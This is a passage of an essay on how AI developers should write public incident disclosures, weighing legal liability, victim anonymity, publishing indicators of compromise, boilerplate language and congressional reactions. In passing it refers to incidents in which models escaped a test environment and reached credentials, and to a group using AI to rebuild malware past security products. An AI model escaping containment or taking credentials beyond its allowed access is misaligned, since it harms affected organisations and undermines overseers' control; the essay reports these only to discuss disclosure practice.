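A company's lawyers would probably want to delete "our test environment failed to contain them", because a plaintiff could quote it in court. The risk is real, but deleting the sentence would not remove the evidence, which a court or an attorney general can demand. Experience in medicine is mildly encouraging. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits after the hospitals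 began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. The study had no comparison group, and the offers of money may have mattered more than the candour. A developer can also limit its legal risk by describing what happened without drawing legal conclusions such as "we were negligent".

Victims may not want publicity. Anthropic did not name the three organisations in its July post and held back most of the transcripts to protect them. It had not yet reached one of the three when it published, so it could not have asked that organisation's permission. The draft names Hugging Face only because the company had already made the incident public. In other cases, "a small retailer" and a description of what the model accessed would be enough for most readers. Specialists may still guess the victim from technical details, so the developer should show the victim those passages before publishing.

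The concern about helping attackers is strongest for descriptions of unfixed flaws and of how a model got past particular defences, and the public can read a disclosure correctly without either. Indicators of compromise are a harder case because attackers read them too. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Published indicators might soon stop working against a group like that. This is a good reason to give indicators to defenders privately first, but a weak reason never to publish them, since organisations outside the private network may still need to check whether someone broke in months ago.

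Fixed headings can also encourage boilerplate, as data breach notices show. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* quotes a warning from Australian academics that "repetitive or vague disclosures" can provoke scepticism. Writers can check for this by asking whether another company could use the same sentence about a different incident. OpenAI's remark in July that safety "must keep pace" with capabilities fails this check. "The models reached several credentials" does better, and would be more specific still if it gave the number.

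The hardest objection to answer is that developers suffer for being candid. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents, members of Congress told the company, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that what it had disclosed was "troubling on its own terms". A developer that had said nothing would have had no disclosure to defend. But the members also complained about what Anthropic had withheld and asked it to match the depth of OpenAI's August report, which, though embarrassing for OpenAI, had become the standard for a competitor. If legislators put the same questions to developers that have disclosed nothing, those developers will gain much less from staying silent.
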